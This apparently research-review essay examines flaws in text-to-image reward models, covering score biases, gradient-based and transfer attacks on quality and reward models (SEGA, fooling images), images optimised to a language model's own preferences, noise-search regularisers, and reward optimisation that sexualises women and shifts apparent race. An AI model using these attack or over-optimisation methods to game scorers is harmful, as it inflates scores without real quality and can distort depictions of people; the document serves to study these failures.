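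HPSv3's training data included some photographs. But the two pictures in each pair differ in more than the effect, because one came from a camera and the other from a generator. Guo and colleagues suspect that a polished, generated look raises the score, so some of the 5.90 may be unrelated to blur or grain. A cleaner test would score the same photograph before and after blurring, with a prompt that asks for blur.

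Their test of facial emotion comes closer to this design. They generated happy faces and used an image editor to make them sad, angry or fearful, aiming to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described one of these negative emotions, HPSv3 scored the matching face above the happy one only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. In the same order, the rates were 55%, 49% and 77% for ImageReward, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

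### Lower scores for more detail

Reward models can also give a picture a lower score for having more detail than its prompt describes. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 800 short prompts and used language models to add details of style, lighting and texture without changing the subject. Six generators made pictures from both versions. The table gives the average scores for pictures from the short prompts, then for those from the detailed prompts.

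| Generator | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 20.689 → 20.395 | 5.884 → 6.169 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.719 → 0.687 | 21.853 → 21.789 | 6.446 → 6.857 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 0.955 → 0.914 | 22.034 → 22.012 | 6.555 → 6.780 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 1.038 → 0.955 | 21.950 → 21.853 | 6.403 → 6.704 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.974 → 0.893 | 21.739 → 21.657 | 6.439 → 6.691 |
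| FLUX.1-dev | 0.982 → 0.967 | 22.021 → 21.899 | 6.642 → 6.846 |

ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 scores fell for all six generators, while the aesthetic predictor's scores rose for all six. Most of the drops were small. The largest in the table, 0.266 in ImageReward, corresponds to a predicted 57% of people preferring the plainer picture. The 0.022 drop in PickScore for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo corresponds to 50.5%, practically a tie.

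Ba and colleagues explain the falls by the way CLIP matches pictures with text. They divide the information in a picture into a part it shares with the prompt and a part that the prompt doesn't mention, and approximate the CLIP score as

score ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the picture)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and two pictures both show all of it. The plain picture has 5 extra units, 9 in total, so its score is 4/√(4 × 9), or about 0.67. The detailed picture has 12 extra units, 16 in total, so it scores lower, at 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50, even though it also shows everything the prompt asked for.

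The formula captures the idea but only roughly approximates a cosine between two learned vectors. It also applies less directly to ImageReward, which doesn't use a cosine but had the largest relative fall. ImageReward may have inherited a similar tendency from BLIP, whose matching scores also fell.

It is less certain that the lower scores are errors. Ba and colleagues report no human votes on these pairs. They infer that the detailed pictures are better because of how they were made and because the aesthetic predictor scored them higher. Someone who typed one of their prompts, "Two people walking over a bridge while holding umbrellas", might love dramatic lighting or find it distracting.

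The penalty for detail doesn't always determine the ranking. In a larger test, Ba and colleagues compared pictures made from detailed prompts with pictures that users had preferred in an expanded version of the Pick-a-Pic data. PickScore ranked the detailed picture higher in 75.4% of pairs, HPS v2 in 71.6% and ImageReward in 58.0%. But the detailed pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which is much newer than the generators used for the original Pick-a-Pic pictures, and their general quality may have outweighed any penalty for detail.

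### Average taste and explicit requests

Reward models thus score some unusual images too high and others too low. ImageReward scored roughly one in seven damaged pictures clearly above the undamaged original, while HPSv3 gave scores that were too low to pictures with grain and blur that the prompt had asked for. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every unusual picture would correct some of these errors and make others worse.

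A low score for static would usually be right, since most prompts, such as "a lighthouse at dusk", don't call for it. But if someone asks for a television with no signal, or for a grainy texture to lay over a film, a low score would penalise the image they requested.

Reward models can be defended on the grounds that they were built to predict average preference, and most people do prefer clean, attractive pictures. Guo and colleagues accept much of this defence. They agree that an average preference exists statistically, and they write that the behaviour they found should not count as a technical failure. But they object to the goal of predicting average taste, because a model that gets better at it may get worse at serving a user who has asked for something else.

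The reply works well when a prompt leaves the style open. It is weaker when the prompt asks for grain, because these reward models score a picture together with its prompt, and the score is meant to match people's judgement after considering both. The evidence doesn't fully settle what that judgement would be, because Guo and colleagues checked which picture people thought fitted the prompt better, and someone can think the noisy picture fits better but still prefer the clean one. If most raters would still choose the clean picture, HPSv3 is predicting their choice correctly.

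The average also depends on whose preferences go into it. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's annotators first had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and training used only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' shared choice exceeded 95%. Almost 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. Agreement filters like these remove careless answers, but also pairs on which people disagree because their tastes differ.

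Prompts that ask for an ugly or noisy picture are probably also rare in the training data. If so, a reward model learns from the comparisons to give noisy pictures lower scores, but learns very little about how the score should change when the user wants noise. For it to learn this, developers would need people to compare pictures under prompts that ask for grain, blur or static.

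## Changing pixels to raise the score

Someone who has a reward model's weights can follow the gradient of the score to change a photograph's pixels until the score is as high as they can get it. Blurring the photograph also changes its score, but only incidentally.

### Gradient ascent on pixels

The search starts from a noise image or a photograph, with a prompt that stays fixed throughout. A program then repeats these steps:

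1. Compute the score of the current picture and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
2. Move each value a short way in the direction that raises the score.
3. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, so that the result is still a valid picture.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new picture, unless the score has stopped rising or the steps have run out.

Some programs move each pixel value in proportion to its gradient. Others use only the gradient's sign and move every value by the same amount. If that amount is 0.01, a value of 0.98 whose gradient stays positive reaches 1 after two rounds and remains there, while a value of 0.50 whose gradient stays negative takes fifty rounds to reach 0. The program recomputes the gradient every round because its sign can change.

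Attackers who want the picture to keep looking like the original limit how far each pixel value can move. This limit is usually written ε. After each step, the program pulls any value that has moved further than ε back to the limit. With ε at 0.03, a value that began at 0.50 must stay between 0.47 and 0.53. A shift of 0.03 is between seven and eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If the score still jumps, the reward model has very probably made an error, because a person would judge the two pictures nearly alike. The linear account explains how such small changes can add up to a large change in the score.

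Without the limit, the search can end at any valid picture, so someone has to look at the result to judge whether it deserves its score. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune described "fooling images", which a classifier assigns to a familiar class with near certainty even though a person recognises nothing in them. The equivalent for a reward model would be a meaningless picture that scores higher than every good one.

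### Attacks on image-quality models

No-reference image-quality models are closely related to reward models. They predict the average rating people would give a picture, without a prompt or a clean copy to compare it with. Like the LAION aesthetic predictor, they learn from ratings instead of comparisons.

In *SEGA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked four of these models: HyperIQA, DBCNN, LinearityIQA and LIQE. LIQE is the closest of the four to PickScore and HPS because it is built on CLIP. The researchers trained the models on photographs from one of two rated collections, CLIVE and KonIQ-10k, and attacked photographs they had held back. On a scale of 0 to 100, the attack pushed scores above 50 down and all others up, so the average shifts mix losses with gains.

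The attacker in these tests cannot see the target model's weights. The attacker could query the target repeatedly and infer the gradient from its scores, but that takes nearly 10,000 queries for a single picture. Alternatively, the attacker can use other models, called source models, to compute a change to the picture, then give the changed picture to the target. Researchers say an attack transfers if it works on a model it was not made for.

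The simplest attack computes the gradient on one source model, keeps only the signs, and changes every pixel value by 0.03 in a single step. SEGA, the new method, computes gradients for ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph on each of three source models, averages all thirty, and then takes the signs. It also cancels changes where the average gradient is tiny or where people would easily notice them.

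Adding noise to the copies smooths out bumps in a source model's score that the target model may not share. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the averaged gradient is at most proportional to

L × σ + C / σ

where σ is the strength of the noise, L is a limit on how quickly the target's gradient changes from one picture to the next, and C is the largest gap between a source model's score and the target's. Too little noise leaves the source models' quirks in place, and too much hides the slope that the attacker is looking for. The sum is smallest when σ equals the square root of C/L. In the experiments σ was 10/255, or ten brightness levels.

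The table gives the average change in the target's score, in points out of 100. The one-step figures use whichever source model worked best against that target, which a real attacker wouldn't know in advance.

| Target model | CLIVE, one step | CLIVE, SEGA | KonIQ-10k, one step | KonIQ-10k, SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 8.6 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| DBCNN | 8.0 | 10.5 | 13.2 | 14.1 |
| LinearityIQA | 12.4 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
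| LIQE | 11.3 | 15.1 | 24.9 | 22.1 |

Attacks can transfer between quality models, but how well depends on the method and the target. When Liu and colleagues averaged the finished changes from the three one-step attacks, the shifts on KonIQ-10k fell to between 2.1 and 4.6 points. This is partly because opposing changes cancel. If the attacks on two source models change a pixel by +0.03 and the attack on the third changes it by −0.03, the average change is only +0.01. SEGA averages before it takes the signs, so every change it keeps has the full size of 0.03.

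The attacks also changed the order in which the models ranked the photographs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order had not changed. After SEGA it was 0.50 for LinearityIQA on CLIVE and 0.56 for DBCNN, but still 0.83 for LIQE. These figures come from attacking every photograph. If someone altered only one picture in a batch, that picture would get the full benefit of the shift in score, so LIQE's fairly stable order offers little protection against this kind of attack.

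Some of the shift in scores may be justified. Liu and colleagues measured how similar the altered photographs were to the originals, where 1 means identical, and found averages of about 0.74 for the one-step attack and 0.85 for SEGA. Faint noise is a flaw in a good photograph, and a careful viewer might also lower its score a little. But this can't explain the shift for photographs that started at 50 or below, because the attack raised their scores while adding noise. The averages don't separate these photographs from those that started above 50.

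An earlier attack by Shumitskaya and colleagues is more worrying for anyone training a generator against a score. It combines gradients from many photographs into one fixed pattern that raises the predicted quality of most pictures it is added to. When computed on its best source model, the pattern moved HyperIQA's scores on CLIVE by 16.8 points, but LIQE's by only 6.4. A generator that learned a pattern like this could add it to every picture, whatever the prompt.

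### Images optimised for a language model's own preference

In one experiment, *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a study by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, ran the search without a limit. It took language models that accept pictures as well as text and looked for the images they preferred most.

They measured preference by forced choice. A model received two experiences, such as two conversations or two pictures, and had to answer A or B when asked which had made it happier. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains that the researchers then fitted a mean μ and a spread σ to each experience so as to match the answers. In this kind of model, which comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the chance that A wins is

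P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z. With means of 1 and 0 and both spreads at 1, A wins about 76% of the time.

The mathematics is close to that of a reward model, but no person made the choices, and the search targeted the language model's own preferences rather than a prediction of human ones. The Center for AI Safety points out that the two can differ greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave attempts to talk it out of its safety rules a much worse score than news that a user was being physically abused. Because these scores aren't meant to represent anyone else's judgement, there is no intended reward they could fail to match. If PickScore gave the same static a top score, that would usually be a mistake, because PickScore is meant to predict what people prefer.

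The researchers directly optimised the pixels of 256-by-256 images. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an unsigned online guide to the study, reports that the search began from uniform noise and ran for 500 steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each value it adjusts. For the open model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the score started at about −2, passed the best natural picture's score around step 75, and levelled off near 4.5.

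People see static in the finished images, but according to the Center for AI Safety, the models describe kittens, baby pandas and smiley faces, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, or a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden with deer and a rainbow. When the researchers searched instead for the least preferred images, the models described distorted faces, blood and worms. The Center calls the preferred inputs euphorics and the least preferred ones dysphorics, and it discourages further work on dysphorics in case AI systems can be harmed.

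The guide reports that when the models ranked 30 images and 644 descriptions of events together, they placed the euphoric images above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

In another test, a model chose repeatedly among four options with identical-looking labels. Each option led to a picture from a different pool: euphoric images, good natural pictures, poor natural pictures or dysphoric images. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the euphoric option in 61% of 100 rounds, Qwen 3 VL 32B in 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B in 82%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

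### Wellbeing or an adversarial example

The Center for AI Safety reads these results as evidence of functional wellbeing, meaning that a system behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. The search used only the forced-choice preference, but other measures improved too. The models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, according to the guide, and the tone of their open-ended answers became more positive. The share of test conversations without a clearly negative reaction rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, which counts against the idea that the images simply confuse the models. The Center concludes that the measures reflect a shared underlying property, because raising one should not have changed the others if they had nothing in common. This is a claim about behaviour,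 and *AISN #72*, an issue of the Center's newsletter, describes the study as agnostic about whether AI systems are conscious.

On the other reading, the images are adversarial examples made by the familiar method but with an unusual target. The model's descriptions are wrong because there are no kittens in the static. Some part of the model has encoded the picture incorrectly, and every later answer depends on that encoding. This one error can raise the preference, the self-rating and the tone together, since an image encoded as kittens and babies would make all three more positive. The test scores don't rule this out, because an adversarial image only has to mislead the model about what the search targeted. A model that wrongly detects a kitten can still do arithmetic correctly. The guide also reports that an image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another. It presents this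 as a difference from ordinary adversarial examples, which often transfer, but the older attacks on quality models also transferred poorly.

If the models' descriptions mention only kittens and babies, neither reading easily explains why the optimised images outscored every natural picture. The Center could say that the search found a stronger stimulus than any in nature. A defender of the adversarial reading could say that the search pushed the internal signals for kittens and babies beyond anything a photograph produces, into a range where the preference score means little.

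The two readings can also both be true. A person who mistakes a coat on a door for an intruder has misread the scene and is still frightened. Showing that the images are adversarial would therefore not settle whether they change a state that works like pleasure, which depends on what the measures track.

Williams argues that the evidence can't yet distinguish such a state from preferences, value judgements or role-play. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the forced choices and the self-ratings was 0.47, so they agree only in part. Models that could end a conversation did so more often when they gave it a low score, but the link was much stronger in some models than in others. A model that had learned which topics are inappropriate might also end conversations about them and report being sad, without having any state like displeasure.

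Williams also writes that the study didn't test whether models act to get more of a good state. The result of the repeated-choice experiment could mean that they do, but an ordinary preference for the images would explain it equally well. Someone with a headache can take a painkiller, which changes the feeling without changing its cause, but none of the three studies Williams examines most closely checked whether a model would do anything comparable.

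Jeff Sebo, who directs the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University, is also concerned that the models may be role-playing. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he told Fortune in an interview it was unclear whether the models express actual feelings or play the character of a helpful assistant. A model playing that character would probably like kittens.

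Williams proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would change the internal signal that tracks a model's preference, keep the conversation the same, and see whether the model ends the conversation more often. This would also avoid the adversarial problem, because it involves no misleading picture.

### Why some optimised pictures look like static

The images a search finds depend on the search method as well as the model, so finding static does not show that these models score static above other images. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used gradient ascent on CLIP to produce recognisable pictures of volcanoes and winter streets, with no image generator and no further training.

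They optimised the cosine between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for a text. HPS has the same form, so the method should run on it with little change. The CLIP models they used reduce the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture to 512 numbers, so near any picture there are at least 150,016 independent directions in which small changes barely affect those numbers. Many different pictures share nearly the same score. Some are recognisable and some look like noise, and a search for a high score could reach either kind.

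Plain gradient ascent usually reaches the noise. Fort and Whitaker changed the search by building the picture as a sum of layers:

picture = 1/2 + 1/2 × tanh(P₁ + … + P₂₂₄)

P₁ is a single coloured pixel and P₂₂₄ is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. The program enlarges every layer to full size before adding them. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the pixel values stay between 0 and 1 without clipping. The search adjusts all the layers at once.

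The layers change how fast different patterns grow, but they still allow static, because the finest layer alone can produce any picture that plain pixel search can, apart from values of exactly 0 or 1. If enlarging the 7 by 7 layer simply copies each number across a block of 32 by 32 pixels, the gradient for that number is the sum of the gradients for all 1,024 pixels in the block. When each pixel's gradient is 0.0001, the sum is about 0.1, and the 7 by 7 layer changes the whole block 1,024 times as fast as the finest layer does. When half are 0.0001 and half are −0.0001, the sum is zero, and the number in the 7 by 7 layer doesn't change. Broad shapes therefore grow faster than static, even when both would raise the score.

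Fort and Whitaker also made it harder for a fragile pattern to score well. At each step, the program scored 32 copies of the picture, each with added noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels, and averaged the gradients over these copies and over three CLIP models. Static that scores well only when every pixel is in the right place tends to lose its high score once the picture shifts. SEGA also averages over noisy copies and several models, to transfer better, but its noise is only about a fifth as strong.

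The researchers compared three versions of the search. Direct pixel optimisation gave a typical adversarial pattern. Adding the altered copies and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent picture, and then adding the layers gave a natural-looking picture. As in photographs, the strength of detail in the finished pictures falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of its fineness. In pure static, fine detail is as strong as coarse detail.

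The results also depend on the model. Some versions of CLIP were particularly bad at producing pictures in this way, and Fort and Whitaker found no obvious reason. A recognisable picture can still be a poor result. CLIP gives a high score to a picture with the words of the prompt written in it, so the search tended to produce pictures containing that text. To discourage this, they gave a negative weight to the picture's match with the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

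The Center's researchers optimised their images pixel by pixel, the same method that produced adversarial patterns from CLIP, so the static may be as much a result of the search method as of the models' preferences. Running the layered search against Qwen 2.5 VL 72B with the same forced-choice target could test this. If the search produced recognisable kittens that scored near 4.5, the model would strongly prefer something that people can also see. If only static could reach that score, the adversarial explanation would be more convincing.

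## Searching a generator's starting noise

A search over pixels can end in static because nothing requires the result to look like a picture. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by searching over an image generator's starting noise instead. The generator is trained to turn random noise into pictures, so ordinary starting noise nearly always gives a plausible picture. But a long search can change the noise until it no longer resembles a random draw, and the generator's output then becomes unreliable.

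### Direct noise optimisation

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, write the generator as a function M that turns noise z into a picture M(z). They keep the generator's weights fixed and look for the z that maximises

r(M(z))

where r is the reward. The search begins with random noise and uses gradient ascent, as the pixel search does, but the program works the gradient back through the generator as well as the reward model, to every number in z. Nobody has to retrain the generator, but the user pays for a new search with every picture.

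Tang and colleagues mostly used Stable Diffusion 1.5, set to make each picture in 50 steps and add fresh random numbers at every step. They included these numbers in z along with the starting noise, which gave the search about 50 times as many values to adjust. The score rose faster than when they changed only the starting noise.

They also prove that each step raises the average reward or leaves it unchanged, if the steps are small enough and the gradient changes smoothly. The proof is about the predicted reward, so it would hold even if the pictures were getting worse.

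### The length of random noise

To make a 512-by-512-pixel image, Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). We can treat these numbers as one point in a 16,384-dimensional space. The point's distance from the origin, called its length, is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Each square averages 1, so the sum is close to 16,384 and the length is close to √16,384 = 128. The length hardly varies between draws. Its standard deviation is about 0.7, and more than 99% of draws have a length between 126 and 130.

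Probability density is highest where every number in the starting noise is zero. At distance R from that point, the density is proportional to exp(−R²/2), so it is exp(8,192) times as high at zero as at a typical draw, a factor with more than 3,500 digits.

Random draws still never land near zero, because there is so little space there. The surface area of a sphere of radius R in this space is proportional to R^16,383. Halving the length from 128 to 64 raises the density by a factor of exp(6,144) but shrinks the surface area by a factor of 2^16,383, or about exp(11,356). A length near 64 is therefore about exp(5,212) times less likely than a length near 128.

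Coin tosses work the same way. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads. But nobody will ever see that sequence, because far more sequences have about 600 heads.

A diffusion generator receives only ordinary noise during training, so the all-zero vector is out of distribution for it, much as static is for a reward model. When Tang and colleagues used the all-zero vector with the prompt "black duck", the picture showed nothing recognisable. They then drew random numbers for a quarter of the vector and copied them into the other three quarters. Such a vector usually has close to normal length, but the picture was again poor. The generator evidently needs noise that has no repeated patterns as well as the right length.

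### Points off the ring and a white duck

Tang and colleagues first showed the problem with a small diffusion model that produces points instead of pictures. They trained it to spread points evenly over a flat ring with an inner radius of 0.8 and an outer radius of 1.2. Then they searched its noise for points with a high value of

r(x, y) = −(x − 1.4)² − (y − 1.4)²

This reward is highest at (1.4, 1.4), which is about 1.98 from the centre and well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every point had left the ring. If the generator had confined the search to the ring, the points would have collected near (0.85, 0.85), where the reward is about −0.61, the highest on the ring.

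The second demonstration used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and rewarded the average brightness of the pixels. The duck looked blue after about 20 steps and was white after 50. By step 20, the researchers' measure of how ordinary the noise was had fallen almost to zero.

The error was in assuming that the generator would keep following the prompt while the search changed its noise. It did not come from a reward model, since brightness is a simple average and the white duck is brighter. A bright background behind a black duck would also have raised the reward.

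### Keeping the noise ordinary

Tang and colleagues address this by adding a regulariser, a term that lowers the objective when the noise becomes improbable. They split z into m short lists of k numbers each, usually pairs (k = 2), and make two checks across the pairs. First, each of the two numbers should average close to 0. Second, the square of each number should average close to 1, and the two numbers should be uncorrelated.

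Write M₁ for the size of the deviation in the first check and M₂ for the size in the second. Standard results in statistics limit the probability that ordinary noise would deviate by more than this:

p₁ = 2 exp(−m × M₁² / 2k)

p₂ = 2 exp(−m × (√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m))² / 2)

Values above 1 count as 1, and so does p₂ if the bracket is negative. The search then maximises

r(M(z)) + γ × average of (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

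where γ sets the strength of the regulariser. The program takes the average over 100 random shuffles of z at each step, because ordinary noise remains ordinary in any order.

If a search adds 0.1 to each of the 16,384 numbers in the starting noise, M₁ is about 0.14 and p₁ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Such noise would practically never occur by chance, though its length, about 128.6, is typical. The all-zero vector passes the first check because its average is 0, but its p₂ is below 10⁻²⁸⁰.

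A simpler regulariser checks only the length. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, add the term

K(z) = (d − 1) ln‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

where ‖z‖ is the length and d is how many numbers z contains. This term is largest when the length is √(d − 1), or 127.996 for 16,384 numbers. It would not catch the shift of 0.1. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, criticise it for this kind of gap. They show a picture of a car that came out badly although the individual noise values followed a normal distribution, because a pattern remained in their arrangement. Their own regulariser also checks how the noise divides between slow and rapid variation, which exposes such patterns at less computing cost than the method of Tang and colleagues.

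To measure the effect of their regulariser, Tang and colleagues searched for bright pictures of black animals and dark pictures of white ones, using 1,000 random starts. With the regulariser, the reward rose a little more slowly, but the pictures matched their prompts better throughout, as measured by CLIP and a second model. In pairs of examples with nearly equal rewards, the regularised search was more likely to keep the animal's colour, and it could make the background almost purely bright or dark instead.

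Keeping the starting noise ordinary doesn't guarantee that the picture's content will stay the same. *MIRA* (2025) proves that two noise vectors that are close together can lead to pictures that are far apart, and gives examples where tiny changes in the starting noise produce markedly different pictures from the same prompt. A regulariser that keeps the noise ordinary can therefore limit the search to pictures the generator might have made anyway, but the search can still choose a very unusual one.

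### Learned rewards and held-out scorers

Tang and colleagues found less drift when they replaced brightness with the LAION aesthetic predictor, HPS v2 or PickScore. The noise became improbable much more slowly, and they reduced γ from 1 to 0.1. They explain that the aesthetic predictor itself gives low scores to strange pictures, so a search for a high score is less likely to produce them. This agrees with the tests on damaged pictures, in which reward models usually scored the undamaged version higher.

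They also checked whether each gain was real by using held-out scorers, which are reward models that play no part in the search. The search raised one of the three scores at a time, and the other two served as the check. Without the regulariser, a search for a high aesthetic score lowered both HPS v2 and PickScore. With the regulariser, neither fell, and the aesthetic score rose about as fast as before. At least some of the unregularised search's gain therefore came from changes that lowered the other two scores.

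The table shows average scores for regularised searches against the aesthetic predictor and, separately, against PickScore.

| Method | Time per picture | Aesthetic predictor | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 seconds | 5.367 | 21.11 |
| Best of many random draws | 10 minutes | 6.531 | 22.09 |
| Noise optimisation | 1 minute | 5.754 | 21.25 |
| Noise optimisation | 3 minutes | 7.202 | 23.17 |
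| Noise optimisation | 5 minutes | 8.587 | 25.13 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a PickScore gain of 0.98 from random draws means that about 73% of people would prefer the selected picture to ordinary output. The gain of 4.02 from five minutes of noise optimisation means that about 98% would. Tang and colleagues report no human votes that could confirm the second figure. The held-out scorers' results are encouraging but can't replace such votes, since all three models build on versions of CLIP and may share some of CLIP's errors.

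Eyring and colleagues did ask people to judge pictures made with their method, ReNO (reward-based noise optimisation). ReNO uses generators that make a picture in a single step, so the gradient is much easier to compute, and a 50-step search takes 20 to 50 seconds. The researchers combined ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIP into one weighted score, because an error that raises a picture's score from one model may not raise its score from the others. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, preferred the optimised pictures to the generator SD-Turbo's unoptimised output up to 77% of the time. Eyring and colleagues warn that such votes can be noisy.

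They also left each of the four scores out of the search in turn. In most cases, at least 80% of the pictures still improved on the omitted score. Searching with only one score brought trade-offs. With ImageReward alone, SD-Turbo's result on a test of whether objects have the requested colours rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but its aesthetic score fell from 5.65 to 5.61. PickScore alone raised the aesthetic score to 5.71 but the colour result only to 0.63.

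Eyring and colleagues deliberately limit the number of steps because they expect the best possible noise to produce an adversarial picture. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) presents a newer method that forces both the noise and its gradient back towards ordinary noise after every step. The paper reports that this method gave the best trade-off between the optimised reward and the held-out one in every combination tested.

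### Sexualised pictures of women

These checks test whether a picture is plausible and whether other scorers rate it highly. They may miss a change in who the picture shows or how that person appears. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by running ReNO with one score at a time. They ran 100 search steps per picture, with ReNO's length regulariser on, and used three one-step generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α.

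For comparison, they ran the same search with a reward that uses no human choices or other training data. It measures only how much fine detail a picture contains, and therefore how well it compresses. The search adds fine detail according to the main text but removes it according to the appendix, so its direction is unclear. Either way, it gives an idea of how much a search unrelated to human preferences changes a picture.

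The first experiment used prompts for full-body photographs of a man or woman. Many prompts also named a race and an everyday activity, such as holding a book or riding a bike. An automatic classifier graded each picture's sexual content as neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers counted every picture not graded neutral. They also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin. They didn't count the face as bare, because a close-up portrait would then count as exposed.

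Optimising for PickScore had the largest effect. On average, the share of pictures graded above neutral rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest rise for any pair of generator and reward model was 25 points, for PixArt-α with PickScore. With PickScore, bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, women lose clothing during the search or move into sexualised poses.

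The 19-point increase includes pictures graded only "low", so it doesn't mean that 19% more women appeared nude. Such classifiers can also flag some people's bodies more readily than others, as the researchers acknowledge. But both figures compare each picture with its own starting point, so a constant tendency to give women higher grades would largely cancel out. The separate measure of bare skin moved in the same direction.

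If the search changes a picture of a clothed woman holding a book into one where she is nude, the picture can still match its prompt, even though the prompt did not specify nudity. A check for static, blur or distorted limbs would not detect the change.

### Shifts in apparent race and gender

The second experiment used prompts that named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators tend to produce the same kinds of people for these prompts, so random starting noise would have given too little variety. The researchers instead made reference pictures with prompts that named a race and gender, then adjusted the starting noise until the neutral prompt produced a similar person. This gave 1,800 starting pictures.

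To classify the people before and after ReNO, the researchers compared each picture's CLIP vector with average vectors for photographs of real people who had reported their own race and gender. The resulting labels describe how CLIP classifies a generated person's appearance, since a generated person has no race or gender to report. The first four columns of figures give the share of each starting group that CLIP classified as White after the search. The last column gives the share of women that CLIP classified as men after the search.

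| Reward | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Women classified as men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% | 16.2% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 96.7% | 38.6% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 86.6% | 25.8% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 78.4% | 11.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 63.6% | 8.3% |
| Fine-detail baseline | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 90.3% | 8.8% |

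On average across the three non-White groups, 89% of pictures ended up classified as White with HPS v2 and 76% with ImageReward. The average was about 20% under the baseline, and close to 20% with PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. PickScore, which sexualised women the most, did little to make people look White, but it moved 16.1% of the White starting pictures into the Black group, compared with 2.3% under the baseline.

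The drift depended heavily on the direction of the reward. The researchers had to search for starting noise that gave, say, a Black doctor from a neutral prompt, so almost any further change might have returned the generator to the people it usually draws. But the baseline search began from the same noise and caused far less drift. When the researchers reversed the search to lower the score, the average share classified as White was only 25% for HPS v2 and 30% for ImageReward.

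CLIP is another possible source of error, because both HPS v2 and the classifier build on it. A search against HPS v2 might change the picture's CLIP vector without changing the person much. However, ImageReward, which builds on BLIP, produced a similar shift, and the people in the published examples change visibly.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average, even when the prompt described the person as "dishonest". Following the gradient of such scores would tend to make people look White. For occupations, scores tended to be higher when the person's gender matched that of most people in the job in the United States. The pictures in a set can also differ in small details such as earrings or background, so race and gender may not account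 for every difference in score.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds that reward models trained on human preferences tend to give higher scores to more attractive faces, though the effect is smaller in ImageReward. The paper notes that some of the edited faces may have come out better than others.

A realistic picture of a White doctor fits a prompt that asks for a doctor, so someone judging it alone would have no reason to object. The change in race is visible only beside the starting picture, or across hundreds of results in which nearly everyone has become White. The change matters most to people who use noise search to improve a picture they already have, because they would expect the person in it to stay the same.

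## Training an image generator to raise the score

A noise search has to start again for every picture. Training the generator's weights against a reward model takes more computation at first, but afterwards the generator makes higher-scoring pictures at its usual speed. However, an error in the reward model can then affect every picture the generator makes, including those for prompts not used in training.

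### With and without the reward's gradient

Researchers train generators to raise the score in two main ways. Gradient methods backpropagate the score's gradient through the image to the generator's weights. Reinforcement learning uses only the score's value.

Xu and colleagues introduced a gradient method called ReFL (reward feedback learning) together with ImageReward. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, describe a recent version:

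1. Draw starting noise and run most of the denoising steps without storing what a gradient calculation needs.
2. Stop late, between steps 30 and 39 of 40 in their set-up, and have the generator predict the finished picture in a single jump.
3. Score that prediction.
4. Work the gradient back through the reward model and the final step, then shift the generator's weights in the direction that raises the score.

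The late stop suits ImageReward, which can't reliably judge earlier predictions.

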